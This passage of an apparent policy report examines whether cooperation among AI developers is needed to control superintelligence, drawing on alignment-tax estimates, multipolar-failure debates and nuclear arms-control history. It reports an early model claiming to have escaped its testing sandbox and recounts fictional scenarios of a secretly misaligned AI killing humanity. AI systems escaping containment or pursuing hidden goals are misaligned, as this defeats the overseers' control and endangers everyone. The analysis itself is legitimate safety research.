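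The alignment tax may therefore be small, or even negative, for today's assistants. Nobody can yet estimate it for a superintelligence, because nobody has an alignment method that developers trust enough to base an estimate on.

### Is any lead long enough?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, instead expects this to take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, careful American companies would have to cooperate with China as well as with one another.

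Lifland's "many years" is a judgement, but even much shorter estimates would use up the leads that people usually discuss, such as Alexander's examples of two and six months. A lead over China is also shared by several American companies, so no one company can use it to slow down while the others continue.

The steps that companies have considered taking alone are much smaller. Amodei has proposed a waiting period between developing a much more capable model and using it to build better ones. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. The AI Futures Project estimated the median delay each would cause:

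| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. A six-week delay to one large training run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A leader with a three-month lead could probably wait 14 days without needing an agreement. If Lifland is right about the size of the tax, the leader would need hundreds of such delays to cover it.

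A leading company can also use its lead to look for partners. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't follow. The company risks only part of its lead, and it can define the pause to suit its own organisation without first negotiating every detail. Irving adds that a promise to pause if others do may be no easier to obtain than a pause, because keeping it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

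### Can AI do the safety research in time?

AI could shorten the safety work. Suppose again that the tax is six months and the lead is three. If AI doubles the speed of safety research, the tax falls to three months, and the leader has just enough time to do the work. But if the rival has similar AI and also works twice as fast, it will catch up in six weeks, so the tax is still twice the lead. Automation helps a lone leader only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rival.

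AI is becoming a capable researcher. Buterin compares the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. AI could also help with safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April and reprinted in the newsletter Fred Talks (2026), examines how language models could improve the supervision of other AI systems.

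Success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. Pachocki notes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on many problems and learn from each result. A plan for controlling a superintelligence has no such check, because the only complete test is to build one. Still, ARC's approach might benefit more than most from better AI mathematicians, since it has turned parts of alignment into concrete technical problems.

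A developer also has to trust the AI that does the research, and obedience isn't enough to justify that trust. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* points out that a system which only follows instructions will build a smarter successor when told to, whether or not the successor is aligned. People would still have to specify what a safe successor is and check that the AI had built one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too scarce and too slow. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the time available matters even if AI does all the work. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. OpenAI is building an automated researcher partly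 to work on alignment, so better evidence should come soon. For now, automation is the most plausible way for a lone developer to reduce a large alignment tax, but nobody has shown that it would help careful developers more than careless ones.

### Could aligned systems contain the others?

If the first superintelligence were aligned, it might protect people from unaligned ones that came later. Careless developers could then refuse to cooperate without dooming everyone. Pachocki expects the world to need powerful aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

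The plan works only if an aligned system comes first, or at least early enough to prepare a defence. Some developer must therefore already have a lead longer than the extra time alignment takes, or an agreement that gives it more time. Containment can't replace either, but it can reduce the number of developers who have to be careful afterwards.

A defence against unaligned superintelligences also has to keep working. If defenders had a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, they would have about a 90% chance of stopping all of ten, but only about a 37% chance of stopping all of a hundred. Limiting how many people can build such systems would therefore be valuable even with an excellent defence.

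Defenders may have more computing power than any single rogue system, and they can count on help from governments and companies. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Some attacks, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, are also hard to undo, and a defence developed in a laboratory still has to reach hospitals and homes.

The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence. Kai Williams reports that an early version of an Anthropic model emailed the safety researcher Sam Bowman to say that it had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which Anthropic was testing it. Systems well short of superintelligence have therefore got past their makers' barriers. People were able to respond to these failures and study them, but that is little evidence that they could do the same with an opponent far more capable than they are. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman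 at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that defenders have only a short time to use the best models to strengthen critical systems.

Belief in containment can also speed up the race. Pachocki calls the need for defence the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but warns developers not to use it as an excuse for recklessness. The surest form of containment would be a superintelligence that stopped anyone else from building one, but its owner would have power over everyone else.

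### Does cooperation only buy time?

If a treaty can't change how a training method behaves, developers who cooperate perfectly will still have the same unreliable methods. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* similarly argues that getting existing AI agents to work together is a different task from creating a new, smarter one and shaping its goals.

The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Carlsmith names three things that developers need for safety: progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back helps little if the other two don't improve. An agreement that froze all AI research could even slow work on safety, since OpenAI's progress on alignment has, according to Pachocki, been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, reading a model's chain of thought became possible only with models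 that reason in writing.

But time matters a great deal if humanity would die without it. Carlsmith argues that people who reject restraint, yet admit that humanity might need it to survive, are in effect planning to die in those cases. Pachocki wants companies to strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI advances, and to coordinate on slowing down where necessary to gain confidence in these measures. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether alignment or slowing down deserves more money and effort, and their positions moved much closer together during the debate.

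Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that because the technical problem is unsolved, a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international agreement to halt its development. A halt would avoid the danger without solving the technical problem, but every country that could build a superintelligence would have to comply. In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky thought that local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible.

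Some opponents of superintelligence argue that coordinating humans not to build one is easier than aligning one. Humans share the same basic needs and have long experience of making and enforcing rules for one another. A superintelligence would be alien to humans and might keep changing itself, so its makers would need an alignment method that kept working as it changed. People who reply that commercial pressure makes a halt impossible assume that human institutions are harder to steer than a machine far smarter than the people who run those institutions.

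That argument is persuasive if alignment is close to impossible, but the two tasks also differ in how long they last, because a halt has to hold every year until someone solves the technical problem. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting five years but only a 55% chance of lasting thirty. Its supporters therefore have a strong interest in technical research too, because the sooner researchers solve the problem, the less time the halt has to last.

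## If alignment were solved, would cooperation still be needed?

Suppose researchers found a cheap, reliable way to make an AI system do what its owner wants, and every developer adopted it. The owners would still compete, and some would want to harm other people. Several researchers have argued that humanity could die out even then. Others think obedient superintelligences would make people so much better at reaching agreements that most of the danger would disappear.

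### How competition could push people out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is to blame. "Multipolar" means that several powerful parties have advanced AI. The main story, the "Production Web", goes like this:

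1. Competing companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry automate.
3. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction and utilities, trade with one another until they need nothing from firms outside their web.
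4. Software and robots replace almost all the remaining workers, who receive generous payoffs.
5. Goods become very cheap. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose track of what they are doing. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people.
6. People realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

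In one of Critch's variations on the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but countries with loose rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax theirs to keep up. People still die out in every version because the pressure to produce more is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or closing one company might achieve little while its rivals carry on. Critch would therefore try to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give each system a strong preference for human survival.

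### Are the systems in this story really obedient?

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano objected that these systems are not aligned. An aligned automated chief executive would explain the situation to the board and keep paying the shareholders. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as it had worked to build factories. The story describes the firms' true goals as opaque products of their early training, which sounds like an ordinary failure of alignment.

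Christiano also doubted that people who looked after themselves would fall far behind their competitors. Suppose one group saves 95% of its income and everyone else saves 99%. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%. Either way, the group would be thousands of times richer than before.

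Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might begin by meeting the board regularly to check that it understands what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to decide more on its own. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed. The boards of competing companies would all prefer to slow down together, but each company would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so. Small errors also add up. If each decision had a 99.99% chance of respecting what people value, the chance that a million independent decisions would all do so would be practically zero.

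Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy for now while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. By that standard, alignment hasn't been solved in the story. But Critch points out that owners might not make full use of a solution, because supervising an obedient system takes time. The alignment tax can therefore apply to using a system as well as to building one.

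The two also disagreed about who would cooperate with whom. Critch feared that the most production-minded parts of rival societies would work together better than the societies themselves. Christiano asked for an example, pointing out that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, which would benefit both firms but doesn't explain why their owners would lose out.

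Christiano thought that reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do, so the best remedy was to improve coordination among existing people and institutions. Critch thought that AI also brought new coordination problems, which needed their own technical research. In a 2021 post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power or system would take over the world. These are personal estimates, and the first scenario assumes very efficient markets. One admirer of the post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

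### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them. People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence simply because others need their work. AI could remove that need:

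| | What people contribute now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, which receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending, which makes up about 70% | AI does the work, so people lose the wages that make them worth selling to |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Governments live on taxes from AI profits, and automated police don't refuse orders |
| Culture | Creators, audiences and communities that keep ideas alive | AI systems create and spread ideas, so an idea can survive even if it ruins the people who hold it |

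The best evidence for the second row comes from "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states become less accountable to their people and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, unlike a fully automated state.

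Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, if the economy grew 100-fold while the share that people controlled fell from 100% to 5%, they would be five times richer but would have little say over the other 95%. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. Both can happen without any AI system disobeying, as managers automate departments because their competitors have and ministers automate agencies to save money.

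Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. Owning stock may not be enough either. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano's arithmetic suggests that owners who keep saving could retain a large share, but it assumes that governments continue to protect their property, and it offers little to people who own nothing.

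Voters might also notice that they were losing power and halt AI progress once it began to hurt them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume this progress continues uninterrupted. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

Their proposals include measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Limits on AI also cost money, so a country that adopted them alone could fall behind, and people might end up with the least power in the most powerful economies. This is a collective-action problem between states, but it concerns how they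 use AI after they have learned to control it.

### The danger of power itself

An obedient system is only as safe as the person giving the orders. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines used that power. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists, but if it does, superintelligences could find it long before people would have found it alone.

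A superintelligence perfectly aligned with its user could still help that user build a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to end the world with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence could supply the competence that such groups have usually lacked.

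Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but armies and some open-source developers may want systems without these limits, and users can remove the limits themselves. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which Kevin Esvelt and others found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology. So one careless developer could undo every other developer's precautions.

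Society can defend itself against dangers that anyone can create, but the defence may be expensive. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which anyone can start for free. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. These defences developed over thousands of years, whereas a superintelligence might reveal new dangers much faster.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research can make matters worse. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop as a safety technique, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and this attracted money and talent to the AI race. Nielsen concludes that companies will pay for this kind of safety anyway, so people who want to help should work on what the market neglects, such as better governance and defences against dangerous technologies.

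This is good evidence that some alignment work speeds up AI, though other companies might soon have found another way to make chatbots presentable. The argument is weaker for research with little commercial value, such as looking for hidden goals that never affect ordinary use. Nielsen accepts that safety will require aligned systems but objects to treating alignment as the whole goal. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment is the goal, because everything would depend on that system's aims. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that companies already had good reason to fund it.

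### Many owners, many superintelligences

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes how obedient systems could lead to war. The people in charge of AI projects will probably build systems that follow their orders, since they like power and trust their own values. The first to succeed could try a "pivotal act", which would prevent anyone else from building such a system. But they may hesitate, because sabotaging foreign laboratories might start a nuclear war. More and more people would then own systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning the systems could design more capable successors.

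Any owner could order a system to hide, improve itself and attack before other owners did. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players. The most ruthless owner is likely to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass death.

The more owners there are, the more likely an attack becomes. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the others. With nine owners, the same as the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is about 16%. With 500 owners, it is more than 99.9%.

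One reader thought the argument contradicted itself, because if the first attacker wins, the attack is itself a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be so hard. Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be dangerous and bloody, which is why the worst people might be the ones to try it. Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside biotechnology. This objection is serious because an owner who expects strong defences and certain retaliation has much less to gain from attacking first.

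Herd changed position somewhat after the discussion, concluding that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. Herd now expected the first owners to see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread. In Herd's view, the best hope was that they would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their systems to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. This would require the owners to cooperate and would leave them with enormous power over everyone else.

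### Could obedient systems do the cooperating?

Carl Shulman, commenting on Critch's post, thought that aligned advisers would prevent most of these disasters. The advisers would tell political leaders plainly that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including them. The governments that control most of the AI industry are few enough to strike a bargain, and they could force companies and smaller countries to comply. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would still knowingly take enormous risks.

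AI could also help enforce a bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, racing yields 4 and holding back yields 3 if the rival holds back, while racing yields 2 and holding back yields 0 if the rival races. If an impartial AI system could detect every racer and impose a penalty of 2.5, racing would yield 1.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Each side would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

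*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, shows how this could go wrong. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI to enforce peace between the two countries. Both governments welcome it, but it is secretly misaligned, like the systems that designed it, and it eventually kills almost everyone. For such an arrangement to work, each government would have to know that the enforcer was loyal to the treaty. That is harder than knowing that its own AI is loyal to it, because its rival helped build the enforcer.

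Even truly obedient advisers might not bring peace, since they would also help a leader who wanted to cheat on a treaty. They could also give bad advice while trying to help. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same whether a machine or a misinformed officer launches the weapons. Shulman replied that an AI trusted with such power should be able to foresee the danger and warn its owner. This seems right for a superintelligence, but leaders might rely on weaker systems too soon because they had done well at other tasks.

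Advisers of this quality would also arrive late. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between people who are still developing AI. Weaker systems may help negotiators before then, but nobody can use an aligned superintelligence to arrange the cooperation that might be needed to build one.

### A claim about control, or about peace?

Nielsen's and Herd's arguments support the claim that people who can control superintelligences must also cooperate to avoid destroying or dominating one another. They don't directly support the strong claim that control will fail without cooperation, because the disasters Nielsen and Herd describe can happen while every owner has complete control of their superintelligence. Someone could accept the first claim and still believe that a single laboratory can solve alignment alone.

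The arguments about competition and gradual disempowerment are closer to the original claim. Each owner could switch off its own system, but only by accepting a loss to its rivals, and nobody could switch off the whole economy without a very wide agreement. People would still control each AI system, in the sense that they could direct, correct or stop it. But they would not control what the systems did together, so humanity would have lost control in the sense of being able to decide its own future.

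The two claims are also connected in practice, because teams that fear what a rival would do with an obedient superintelligence have a reason to race for one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this fear appears as enmity, and the more enmity there is, the fewer safety precautions a leading team can take. A believable promise to share power and wealth after the race could therefore make it easier to build a controllable system.

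## What do nuclear arms control and other agreements show?

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by agreement, sometimes successfully. Nuclear weapons have by far the longest record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with rules for checking compliance, compared with only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War. None of these agreements dealt with anything like a superintelligence, but they help explain when rivals keep their promises.

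### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this offer as a rare case in which influential people seriously considered surrendering a powerful technology that only their country had.

The offer grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers wrote for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain too great an advantage.

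Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He explained in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that international ownership would simplify inspection. Because only the international authority would be allowed to do dangerous work, inspectors who found anyone else doing it would not have to work out whether the purpose was peaceful.

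Baruch also considered how much warning the world would have. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Baruch therefore wanted violations to bring "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no great power could veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Gromyko wanted countries to consider enforcement only after the ban took effect.

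Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that inspectors might find targets for an American attack, since several American generals favoured striking it before it had a bomb. Soviet officials expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority.

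Baruch's team spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Critics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide for themselves whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

In December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

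### Could the plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports, from Stalin's own papers, that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, so the Soviet position was more flexible than it first appeared. But he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal helped with that whether or not he wanted a deal.

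American support was weak too. Many officials saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" and expected the American monopoly to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The monopoly lasted four years. If today's leaders overestimate their lead in the same way, they may refuse to bargain while they still have the most to offer.

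Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union could have found a fair bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. This gives some hope for AI, because the leading American and Chinese developers are much closer to each other than the Americans and Soviets were in 1946, so both could give up the same thing at the same time. But inspection remains an obstacle. Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the Soviet Union's survival, and states may feel the same about foreigners inspecting their most advanced AI.

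*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a world monopoly. States turned to partial measures after 1946, and several lasted for decades.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, but obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

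The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks this promise much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. They aim to detect a loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, because a country could quickly turn it into a bomb.

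Countries accepted these inspections partly because nuclear plants are fairly separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they had little reason to fear for other industries. Inspections also let West Germany prove to Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb. An inspector in an AI data centre might come across many more secrets, including those of other companies and the armed forces.

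In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors can also miss what a country doesn't declare. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and more inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was complying. Iran later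 began to break the limits.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors return to them by November 2026. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the IAEA has also never inspected a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to it in 2025. The IAEA can warn governments, but it depends on them to respond and on the inspected country to admit inspectors.

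The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains countries that don't have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not police the arsenals of the five that may keep them. An agreement to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to restrain the leaders in AI, because they are the most likely to build one. The similar agency for AI that OpenAI called for in 2023 would therefore have to do much more than the IAEA does.

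### American and Soviet limits on missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two leaders in nuclear weapons, eventually restrained each other. In 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, a limit later reduced to one.

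Missile defences can drive an arms race. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. If its rival builds defences that would stop half of them, the country needs 200. The rival then needs better defences, and so on. A limit on defences removes this reason to build more warheads.

By 1972 each country could also destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few extra missiles gave little advantage. Cheating was hard to hide as well. Missile silos are large and fixed, so each side could count the other's by satellite without sending inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites.

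The United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos, but not the warheads inside each missile. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing during the 1970s. Limits on AI could fail in the same way. If an agreement restricted only the number of chips a developer used, the developer would have more reason to look for algorithms that achieved more with each chip.

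Later treaties went further. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty abolished a class of missiles. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range weapons, inspectors stayed at certain missile factories around the clock and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites SALT as proof that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake.

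The same history shows how fragile a bargain between two countries can be. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller states. It left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2022, Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

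The first limits on long-range missiles also came 26 years after Baruch's speech. In that time the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba and learned much about each other's forces. Developers of superintelligence may not have decades to build trust and may not survive an equally serious crisis.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and possessing biological weapons. Negotiators agreed on it in less than four years, partly because they left out inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many officials doubted that such weapons had much military use.

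The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat, the organisation at its centre, employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the true size of the programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

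Biopreparat is the strongest historical warning against relying on promises about AI, because a secret AI project can look like an ordinary data centre, just as a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. However, inspections might not have caught Biopreparat. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for biological inspections because it thought a country could still hide its work and worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

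Chemical weapons have much stricter rules. Since 1997, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been able to demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the other may not refuse. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors found this out, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The veto can therefore matter a great deal when a great power's ally cheats, though Baruch's critics were right that it hardly matters when the cheat is a great power.

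### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements protects the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, and every country has now joined.

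The United States had good reason to cut its CFCs even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If it had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Because cutting CFCs was the better choice whatever other countries did, the United States faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

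Substitutes for CFCs kept the cost down. They were not all ready in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. The protocol created that market and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them pay for the change.

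Even so, someone violated the ban on one gas, CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that its emissions had been rising since about 2012. Air samples indicated that eastern China was a major source, and emissions fell sharply soon afterwards. A violation that leaves traces in the air worldwide is unusually easy to detect, yet the evidence took about six years to become public.

The closest parallel to the Montreal Protocol in AI would be an inexpensive alignment method that developers wanted to use anyway. A rule could then speed up its adoption and keep less careful competitors from undercutting developers who use it. If a developer has to fall behind its competitors to control a superintelligence, the Montreal Protocol is a poor guide.

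### Why do some agreements last?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that anyone can overuse, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers list the good fishing spots and draw lots for them at the start of the season. Each boat then moves to the next spot every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it is will soon notice an intruder.

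In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
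- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones in several layers.

In AI, the shared resource is the margin of safety, and a developer overuses it by speeding up.

The Montreal Protocol meets most of Ostrom's conditions. It names the gases it covers, its members meet regularly to tighten the limits, and a country that breaks them usually gets help before it faces a penalty. The American and Soviet missile treaties had only two parties, which set up joint commissions to settle disputes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no monitors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets unequal rules for countries, and penalties often depend on great powers with allies to protect.

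Baruch's insistence on swift and severe punishment also looks like a mistake by Ostrom's standards. Few people would believe a threat of war over a minor breach, and a country that took it seriously would have more reason to keep inspectors out.

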